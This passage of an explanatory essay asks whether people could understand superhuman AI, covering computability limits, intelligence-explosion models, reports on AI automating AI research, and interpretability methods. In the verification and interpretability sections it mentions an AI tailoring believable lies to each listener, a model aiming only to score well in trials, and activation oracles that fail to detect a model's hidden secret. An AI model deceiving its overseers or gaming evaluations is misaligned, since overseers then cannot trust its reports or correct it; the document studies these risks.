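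Rice's theorem means that no method will work on every AI system, but there may still be one that works on the system a laboratory has just built. A program that consists of the single instruction "print 7" obviously prints 7, and software engineers can prove useful facts about much larger programs, especially if they write them with a proof in mind.

The theorem also has nothing to do with superior intelligence, because it covers badly written programs as much as brilliant ones. A superintelligent machine could not build the universal checker either. If such a limit were enough to make machines incomprehensible to people, it would also make them incomprehensible to other machines, and even ordinary accounting software would be incomprehensible.

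Stephen Wolfram similarly argued that some programs behave in such complicated ways that nobody can find out what they will do without running them, a property he called computational irreducibility. Yampolskiy cites this in support of unpredictability, but also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible physical processes become predictable when the observer ignores small-scale details. Engineers ignore such details when they calculate the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

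Yampolskiy also argues from the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. He pairs each decision with a mathematical conjecture and each explanation with a proof. Since some true conjectures have no proof, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation.

Yampolskiy's pairing of machine decisions with mathematical statements is the weak part of his argument, because explaining why a machine did something is different from proving that it was right. If a machine bets on a statement it can't prove, the explanation may be that the statement held in the first billion cases it tried. Gödel's theorem also limits machines, so it does not imply that they would have reasons only humans couldn't understand. Yampolskiy himself says that the pairing need not preserve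 the meaning of the decisions.

Yampolskiy comes closer to identifying a real difference between people and machines by comparing kinds of automata. An automaton with a fixed number of internal states cannot check whether the brackets match in a text of unlimited length, because it has to remember how many are still open and eventually runs out of states. A machine with an unlimited stack of memory can do it easily. Yampolskiy thinks people would be like the weaker machine, since they can hold only about seven items in mind where a machine might hold a trillion. But people can write things down, which gives them more memory whenever they need it. He concedes that with infinite time they would belong to the same class as the machines, so the limit he describes is practical rather than absolute.

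### Is there a ceiling on understanding?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the same branch of theory to argue the opposite. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a post on his blog, he accepted that the singularity is compatible with the known laws of physics, but had "real trouble" with the idea that future machines would be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. Finite automata are much weaker than Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. There is no similar step up from Turing machines, because above a certain threshold every computer can simulate every other, though some take longer.

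If people are above that threshold, a machine can have greater speed and memory than they do but not a fundamentally higher kind of computation. Aaronson concluded that people could follow the history such machines made, but only by playing it back in "extreme slow motion". In the same post he guessed that human-level AI was many centuries or even millennia away. That looks much too cautious in 2026, but his argument about comprehension doesn't depend on it.

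One good rejoinder is that the slow motion might be too slow to be useful. Aaronson imagined someone who thinks ten thousand times as fast as an ordinary person. An ordinary person would need forty years of non-stop study to replay about 35 hours of that thinking. Many people could share the work, but only if the thoughts divided neatly into separate parts.

The other rejoinder is that a person can simulate a process without understanding it. In principle, someone could train a very long-lived dog to press the right lever at each step of a program that does calculus. The dog would be carrying out the computation but would not understand calculus. In the same way, a person with a pencil and unlimited time could carry out every step of a superhuman machine's reasoning without understanding it. Aaronson's ceiling applies to what people could compute, so it does not settle the missing premise,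 which is about what they could understand.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can. He thinks understanding depends on the ability to invent explanations, criticise them and replace them with better ones, and that people can use computers to make up for differences in speed and memory. He considers this ability all-or-nothing, and thinks humans have it but dogs don't. If something could be explained to another mind but never to a human, even one with enough time and memory, part of the world would be closed to human reason in principle. Deutsch thinks believing this is little different from believing in the supernatural.

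Deutsch's claim that humans are universal explainers supplies the step missing from Aaronson's argument, but it is the least secure part of the combined argument. Computer scientists can prove that a particular machine is a universal computer because they have an exact definition of one, but nobody has a comparable definition of a universal explainer, so Deutsch's claim is a conjecture. The success of science supports it, but this evidence is biased because it includes only ideas that humans were able to understand.

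Memory may also matter more than Deutsch allows. Suppose an idea made sense only to someone who could consider ten thousand facts at once, because each fact was significant only in relation to all the others. A notebook can store the facts, but a reader who can hold only about seven things in mind at a time still has to see how they fit together. Mathematicians deal with smaller versions of this problem by inventing a single concept that combines many facts and reasoning with that instead. This has worked very well, but it requires an idea that can be divided into parts small enough to hold in mind.

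Lifespans limit understanding in a similar way. If an idea took three hundred years of study to understand, nobody would live long enough to understand it, even if every lesson were clear. Each generation could leave notes for the next, but the next would still have to start learning from the beginning. People would need a faster way to learn the idea, and there might not be one.

Deutsch and his opponents therefore disagree most deeply about whether every good idea can be broken into steps that a person can learn in a lifetime, and neither side has proved its position.

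### Finding an answer and checking it

People can recognise that an answer is right without being able to find it themselves. Factoring, which means finding the numbers that multiply to make a given number, is a simple example. To factor 8,051, someone could divide it by each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on). The first 22 primes leave a remainder, and the 23rd, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Someone who is told "83 and 97" can check the answer with one multiplication: 83 × 97 = 8,300 − 249 = 8,051.

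The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. If a 100-digit number is the product of two 50-digit primes, factoring it by this method would mean trying about 10⁴⁷ primes or more. Computers have much better methods, but whichever method produced the answer, a patient schoolchild could check it by hand with about 2,500 single-digit multiplications and some addition.

So superhuman ability need not prevent all human judgement. People may be able to predict a machine's answer only if they could find it themselves (Premise 2), but they can judge the answer without finding it. Yampolskiy similarly concedes that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating it, though he reasonably adds that for some algorithms both might be beyond the smartest human.

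Checking can work even when there is no short answer to hand over. In the 1980s computer scientists developed the interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover convinces a much weaker verifier by answering unpredictable questions. In the usual illustration, a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks her if he swapped them. If the balls are different colours, she always knows, but if they are the same, she can only guess and will be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

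Around 1990, Adi Shamir and others showed that a verifier can use this method to check claims about any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The verifier needs only a modest amount of computation, even if solving the problem would take an astronomically long time. One such problem is whether a player can force a win in a chess-like game of limited length. A person with an ordinary computer could therefore, in principle, become almost certain that a superhuman machine was right about a game that no human could analyse.

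But the colour-blind man doesn't learn what red looks like. Checking can protect people from wrong answers, but they may still not understand the answers that pass.

A machine's aims are also much harder to check. Anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the factors together, but no equivalent calculation shows whether the drug-design system from the previous section aims to cure patients or only to do well in trials. Interactive proofs don't help, because they verify only exact mathematical statements, and nobody has expressed good intentions as one. Asking the machine is no better, because, as Yampolskiy points out, an advanced AI could tailor believable lies to each listener. Researchers might find evidence by examining its internal computations, but they would have to know how to recognize an intention in them.

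### Which version survives

Almost by definition, no unaided person could foresee every choice made by machines with superhuman intelligence. But people might still understand those choices afterwards, just as a beginner who can't predict Magnus Carlsen's chess moves can have them explained after he plays them.

Superhuman intelligence doesn't imply that humans couldn't understand a machine's reasons. Some of those reasons would be beyond us only if they couldn't be broken down into steps that people could learn. Vinge's comparison with animals makes such reasons imaginable, but neither he nor Yampolskiy showed that they would exist, and Aaronson and Deutsch haven't ruled them out.

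It is much more plausible that humans would fall behind in practice. Machines might produce explanations that people could follow one at a time, but so quickly and at such length that people never caught up. In Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?*, Yampolskiy says that once machines take over science and engineering, "the progress is so quick, you can't keep up." This fits Vinge's milder claim of 1998, but more time and more readers could in principle let people catch up.

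Extra time would help people less in working out the machines' aims. Specialists would probably understand more of a difficult proof after studying it for another century, but after a century of watching a machine behave well, they might still not know whether it shared their goals or had some other reason to behave that way.

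## Does the singularity require machines that improve themselves?

A singularity in Vinge's sense does not require machines that improve themselves, because human engineers might build a machine that nobody can understand. But most people who expect a singularity think it will come through recursive self-improvement, with each AI system building a better successor. That process would leave people less time to study each machine before the next one arrived. Whether progress would keep accelerating or slow down depends on a few quantities that researchers have only recently begun to estimate.

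### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, so he welcomed the intelligence explosion he expected it to start. He argued that such a machine would be better than people at designing machines, so it could design one better than any that people had designed, including itself. An intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow, he wrote.

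This reasoning supports only one further machine, but an explosion needs a long series of them, with gains that don't shrink too fast. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its builder, the fiftieth is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original builder. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never get more than about 21% above the starting point.

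The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided the argument into smaller steps. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a human and "AI+" for one that surpasses the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
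3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning if nothing gets in the way. According to Prinz's (2013) summary of the argument, Chalmers also allowed that AI might take centuries to arrive and that each later step might take decades.

To support the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine that engineers could in principle imitate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he assumed that people would build AI by a method they could extend, for example by adding hardware or improving a learning program. Copying a human brain might not be such a method, because even a perfect copy would be no more intelligent than the original.

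The third premise repeats Good's step. Chalmers saw that it needs a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis fails when each gain is half the previous one. Chalmers thought denying it was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument, and in his reply to 26 commentaries he was mildly disappointed that nobody had concentrated on it.

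He also listed possible defeaters:

- Intelligence might have a limit not far above the human level, human-level machines might fall just short of being able to improve on themselves, or returns might diminish.
- The ability that machines amplify might have little to do with the abilities people care about.
- A disaster might interrupt the work, or resources might run out.
- People or machines might lack the motivation to continue, or someone might actively prevent it.

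In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) develops the worry that machines might amplify the wrong ability. AI companies have increasingly concentrated on coding and AI research, and he doubts that general superintelligence would come soon after they automate that research. A system could keep getting better at raising test scores without getting better at running a hospital.

### When growth runs away

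A simple equation shows how much depends on the size of the gains:

dI/dt = c·I^k

Here, I is the level of machine intelligence and dI/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant c covers everything else that affects that speed, such as the number of human researchers and chips. The exponent k measures how strongly the present level of intelligence affects that speed. If machines become 1% more intelligent, they improve about k% faster.

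Smarter machines do better research, but the problems that remain are harder, and these two effects move k in opposite directions. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the first effect as recursive self-improvement and the second as diminishing returns.

The table shows the level of intelligence over time for three values of k, with c = 1 and a starting level of 1. The units of time are arbitrary.

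| Time | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 36 | about 22,000 | no value |

With k = 2, the level at time t is 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity at t = 1. The level reaches infinity at a finite time for any k above 1, but later when k is closer to 1. With k = 1.1, it does so at t = 10. Growth is exponential when k = 1 and slower when k is below 1, so in both cases the level stays finite at all times.

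At t = 0.5, halfway to the explosion, the three levels are still so close that measurement noise could easily hide the difference. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

No real machine could follow the k = 2 curve all the way. The equation assumes that every gain feeds back instantly, but companies need time to train and test each successor, and they have limited chips and electricity. Eventually k must fall. A real explosion would therefore be a period in which k stays above 1, and the machines might end up slightly or enormously more intelligent depending on how long it lasted.

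Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes delay and rising difficulty in his model. He defines a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa/σ

Here a is the boost that a gain in AI ability could give to later research, χ is the fraction of that boost that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 1, then R is 1.5, and small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. The gains can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 per cycle, however much research a company does, so with a six-month cycle the limit is a factor of 2.25 a year. If σ rises above 1.5, R falls below 1 and the amplification ends.

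In this model, the speed of progress doesn't reliably show whether progress is self-sustaining. A company that doubles its spending may advance faster without changing R, the reproduction number, and R can pass 1 before anyone notices a speed-up. Two companies can also sustain the process together when neither could alone. If a gain at either company produces 0.7 of a further gain there and 0.4 at the other, R is 0.7 for each company alone but 1.1 for the two together.

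In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Althoff and colleagues use economics to arrive at a similar threshold. Above it, when k is greater than 1 in the simple equation, progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration". They quote Good's "unquestionably" and reply that even full automation of AI research might not be enough to cross the threshold.

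### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues in detail against expecting runaway growth. The hypothesis is that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement, and that this will cause a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad mainly disputes the assumption that growth will accelerate.

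He first argues that growth rarely accelerates for long, so anyone who predicts that it will for intelligence needs unusually good evidence. Defenders can reply that computing has had long runs of exponential growth. For example, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review. But that growth came from companies spending more money, so it is weak evidence that intelligence can drive its own growth.

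Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists have found this in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research. The usual reply is that AI systems could supply the extra research. Cunningham and colleagues combine the two effects in an illustrative example. If a 1% improvement in algorithms made human researchers' later discoveries 0.4% faster, progress would slow down. But if it also produced better AI researchers who added another 0.7%, the total would be 1.1% and progress would accelerate. Ideas can therefore become harder to find without preventing an explosion.

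A third objection is that bottlenecks could limit the gains from AI. Suppose a company trains a model in two steps that cost $50 million each. If AI makes one step free, the total cost only halves, and further work on that step saves nothing more. The company would then have a strong reason to use its AI on the other step, but that step might require judgement the AI lacks, or experiments that take months.

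Physical limits are the fourth difficulty. Chips, electricity and buildings cannot multiply as fast as software, and politics can also limit their growth. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Better algorithms partly offset these limits because they get more out of existing chips. According to one estimate the paper uses, the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year.

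Some algorithms, however, help only at large scale. The paper illustrates this with an extreme model in which ability equals computing power multiplied by either algorithm quality or computing power, whichever is smaller. With computing power fixed at 10, raising algorithm quality from 1 to 10 raises ability from 10 to 100, but raising quality further to 1,000 leaves ability at 100.

Finally, Thorstad points out that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear improvements in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting. Whether an improvement looks linear depends partly on the scale. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds by ten, so a program that gains 400 points a year improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so the question of whether its growth is exponential may have no answer.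 It makes more sense to ask how much AI systems speed up the next round of research.

Thorstad is right that Chalmers's premises do not settle this question. Yudkowsky, who defends the idea of an explosion, also treats the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem. But the objections don't show that growth would taper off, because each one describes a slowing effect that stronger feedback could overcome.

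### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does everything from identifying a problem to deploying the solution. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

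Anthropic estimated these shares from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged two weaknesses, the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work. The shares also don't measure speed. If AI instantly did the work that had taken 26% of a project's hours, the remaining 74% would still take as long as before, so the project would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The Decoder reports that human code review had already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic by the summer.

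OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it. A chart in OpenAI's report, highlighted by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. This is good evidence that researchers use the agents, but it doesn't measure how much more they discover.

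AI agents were much less successful on one difficult task. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours on each 1% gain. METR then had six AI models start from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. The result fits the view in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) that agents had so far found mainly the easy improvements.

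Agents may be getting better at choosing what to try. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions about AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues used published figures to estimate whether AI progress had become self-sustaining. They multiply three quantities and ask whether the result exceeds 1:

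- the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%, which they put at about 1 because both had been tripling each year;
- the proportional rise in research effort that comes from a gain of one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score;
- the number of index points that better algorithms bring, for which their estimate is 6.5 per unit of improvement on a logarithmic scale.

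Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. To estimate the actual increase, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic engineers had reported being four times as productive with Claude. If productivity had quadrupled over those 16 points, each point would have added about 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4.

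That would put the feedback at roughly 60% of the strength needed. The authors call the calculation very rough. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the true feedback weaker. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. In a July research note for METR (2026), Cunningham and a co-author wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities."

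Newer evidence from inside Anthropic makes the September estimate less reassuring. METR spent eleven weeks examining confidential research and unreleased models and interviewing staff, then published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

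METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was uncertain about the figure. It also found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks that could slow progress over the next year, which counts somewhat against Thorstad's third objection. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help.

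Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The 1.9 figure also applies to benchmark scores at one company, so progress on messier problems may have been slower.

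Even if the figure of 1.9 is accurate, it does not show that the acceleration would sustain itself. The pace might double once and then stay at that level, as it would if c doubled in the growth equation while k remained below 1. A direct test would also require holding staff and computing power fixed, which Anthropic did not do.

Staff polls suggest that the feedback may be getting stronger. Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If productivity had doubled, and the new model scored no more than about five points higher, each point would have added roughly 15% to productivity, the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' model. But METR considers the polls unreliable, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's models improving nearly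 twice as fast with help from AI*. People who work faster with AI also still have to wait for experiments to finish.

Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who believes Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Crossing that threshold would be serious for the company, but it concerns the pace of progress and doesn't show whether progress would keep accelerating without more people and chips.

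Researchers were divided about an intelligence explosion before any of this evidence existed. In 2016, AI Impacts surveyed them about the argument that once machines do nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 29% thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% thought the chances were about even, and 50% thought it was unlikely or quite unlikely. More recently, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Such a system would not guarantee an explosion, because each successor might be only slightly better than the last.

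### Fast machines and slow readers

Machines could produce results faster than people can understand them, even without accelerating. Suppose they produce 500 important results a year and specialists can study only 400. The backlog then grows by 100 results every year. With acceleration, the backlog eventually grows much faster. If the machines start with 100 results a year and double their output annually, specialists keep up for three years, but by the end of the fifth they have a backlog of 1,600 results, or four years' work. In the tenth year alone, the machines produce 51,200 results.

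These specialists would only have fallen behind, which is not a singularity under the strict definition. An intelligence explosion would meet that definition only if it also led to machines whose reasons or aims people could never discover, however much they studied them.

Slower growth could lead to such machines too. Suppose people can no longer understand machines once I reaches 100 in the growth equation. With k = 2, that happens at t = 0.99, and with k = 1 at about 4.6. With k = 0.5, there is no explosion and the percentage growth rate keeps falling, but I still reaches 100 at t = 18. Weak feedback only delays that point, unless growth stops before I reaches 100. Human engineers could also do all the work of improving the machines.

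Self-improvement could make machines harder to understand even if it happened slowly. When people design a model, they choose its structure and training data, even if they can't read what it learns. If a machine made those choices for its successor, people might not know the reasons for them either. According to Mint, Anthropic has warned that AI that helps build more capable AI could make those systems harder to understand and control. The machines might also be able to explain their successors and build tools for examining them, but people would need a way to tell whether the explanations were honest.

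People might also be able to follow an intelligence explosion. They would need to study only the generation in use, just as a student can learn calculus in a year without retracing the centuries of work that led to it. The improvements might also be easy to understand. Engineers can go through the 82 steps of the NanoGPT speedrun one at a time, and if AI agents found the next 82 in a week, a clear record of each would still let people see why training had become faster. But people could understand this without knowing what the trained model had learned.

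## Can humans understand how today's AI systems reach their answers?

Researchers can follow some of the steps a large language model, such as Claude or GPT, takes to reach an answer. But nobody can fully explain how a leading model writes even one paragraph. Its developers can look up every number inside it but don't know what most of them mean.

### Nobody wrote the rules

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies and adds them many times, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, which start random. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. After a vast number of adjustments, the model can write code or translate Hebrew.

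Engineers write the program that trains a model, but they don't choose the final values of its parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. In ordinary tax software, a programmer has labelled one of the numbers "income", but the billions of numbers in a trained network have no such labels.

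*The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that people also used steam engines long before they understood them. The effort to understand them led to thermodynamics, which gives some reason for hope about AI, although a steam engine has far fewer parts to explain.

Researchers began with the model's neurons, units that each compute a single number. They hoped to find one that was active whenever the text was about cats, another for chairs, and so on. Instead, many neurons responded to several apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept.

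*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". With 1,000 neurons there are 499,500 such pairs, and real combinations can involve many more neurons. If a cat sits on a chair, all three neurons fire, which is ambiguous because the pair for "bread" is also firing. But most concepts are absent from any given sentence, so this ambiguity can be rare enough for the model to work well.

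### Features and circuits

Interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to untangle these combinations. Researchers use it roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations, the numbers its neurons produce, at one layer.
2. Train the autoencoder to rebuild each list of activations by adding together a few patterns, called features, from a long list.
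3. Collect the passages where each feature is strongest and look for what they have in common.
4. Strengthen or remove the feature inside the model and check that the output changes as expected.

In symbols, the autoencoder approximates the activations x by f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, where each d is a feature and each f is its strength. Training minimises

‖x − (f₁d₁ + … + fₙdₙ)‖² + λ(|f₁| + … + |fₙ|)

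The first part is the error in rebuilding x. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that pushes most of the strengths to zero. In 2023, Anthropic researchers used this method to split one 512-neuron layer of a small model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

The last step in the list matters because a label can fit the examples someone happened to look at and still be wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, requires researchers to derive predictions from a proposed mechanism and test them by intervening in the model.

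Sparse autoencoders proved less reliable than they first seemed. According to the Astral Codex Ten guide, different teams produced different feature maps of the same model. A feature that supposedly meant "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. When researchers tried to use the maps for practical tasks such as lie detection, simpler methods usually did as well or better.

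Knowing what the features are also doesn't explain how the model uses them. In March 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for tracing the connections between features. The researchers replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable substitute built from features, calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, and drew the strongest links as a graph.

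When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The researchers tested this by replacing the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Willison (2025) highlights another finding, that the same prompt in three languages used similar circuits.

The researchers estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and acknowledged that their published examples were successes. Even a good graph covers only one prompt, so the Dallas graph doesn't show how Claude writes a poem.

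Researchers have since tested interventions on a larger scale. Techno-Science's *Researchers probe an AI’s brain and manipulate its response* describes a method called DISCOVER, which separates what an element is from the role it plays. The correct answer to −2 + 3 × −4 is −14. When researchers replaced the model GPT-OSS's internal representation of the 3 with that of an 8, it answered −34, the correct answer to −2 + 8 × −4. Across 31 types of change in arithmetic, logic, programming and language, the answer changed as expected in an average of 90.3% of cases. All the exercises were well defined, and researchers knew in advance which element to look for.

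### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published by Anthropic in July, introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for finding words that a model is ready to use but has not written.

If researchers slightly change an activation in the middle of a model, the change passes through the later layers and alters the chances of various tokens appearing, immediately or later on. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. For a single prompt, it would largely reflect the peculiarities of that prompt, so the researchers averaged over 1,000 prompts:

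J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Here, h_layer is the list of activations at the layer under study, and h_final is the list at the last layer, from which the model computes its next token. Multiplying a given set of activations by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives every token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activations tend to make the model produce across many contexts, even if it never produces them in this one.

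In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". The model wrote only the sentence about the painting.

The researchers also tested whether these words affected what the model did. They asked it to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and swapping in the pattern for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby".

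They then split the model's internal pattern for a concept into a part that the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance. Yet swapping only that part moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder at the same strength. The remainder's effect disappeared when the researchers blocked it from influencing the readable part. This is good evidence that the lens finds something the model uses when it reports a concept.

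However, these readable patterns never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations at any layer. The model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When it continued a story set in the past, it used the right tense, but "past" appeared among the lens's top words only when the researchers asked when the events took place. The lens is also hard to read in roughly the first third of the model, and in its basic form it misses concepts that take more than one token to write.

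### Asking another model

Other tools use one AI model to describe another's activations in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced one in May 2026, partly because experts still had to interpret the output of earlier tools. A similar tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor could ask it, for example, whether the other model is hiding a goal.

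Activation oracles give answers that are easy to read but can be wrong. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that existing oracles often made things up or gave vague answers, and that four changes to their training brought only marginal gains in ability. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that another team judged half of the oracles' free-form answers too generic to check. Dubach warns in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the text from Anthropic's tool can contain false claims and depends on which layer the tool reads.

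*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports a more worrying failure. The researchers trained models to keep a secret word, as in the party game Taboo, then trained oracles on those models' activations. They had reason to expect the oracles to become especially good at finding the word, but the oracles became unable to detect it. An oracle is also a trained network, so when it reports no problem, it may only have learned to overlook one.

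Oracles are somewhat useful. In the tests reported in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, all four oracles found the secret word more often than the one time in twenty expected from guessing. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one had the higher confidence more than 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These confidence levels would help an auditor decide which answers to check first, but they aren't reliable enough to settle which answers are correct.

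### Are single neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability start-up Goodfire argued that researchers had been too pessimistic about interpreting neurons. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, so it seemed to combine two concepts at random. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointy objects, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. It also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a snail's shell.

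In 2023, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70% have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, his estimate is roughly 90%, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

The 70% figure comes from a random sample of 500, so its margin of error is only about four percentage points. A bigger uncertainty is what counts as one meaning, because a broad enough label, such as "pointy objects", can make almost any collection seem to share one. The snail's shell eases this concern by showing that the label also rules things out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work an important advance but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. One reason is that they come from different models.

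Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that even if researchers can describe what a neuron does, they will struggle to guarantee that the description is complete. A neuron for pointy objects might do something quite different in combination with another neuron. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, too many for anyone to label one by one.

Some of the most excited reactions Mowshowitz quotes came from OpenAI employees. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. These talks are a reason to give more weight to replication than to enthusiastic reactions, though they don't count against the findings.

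### Does the chain of thought give the real reasons?

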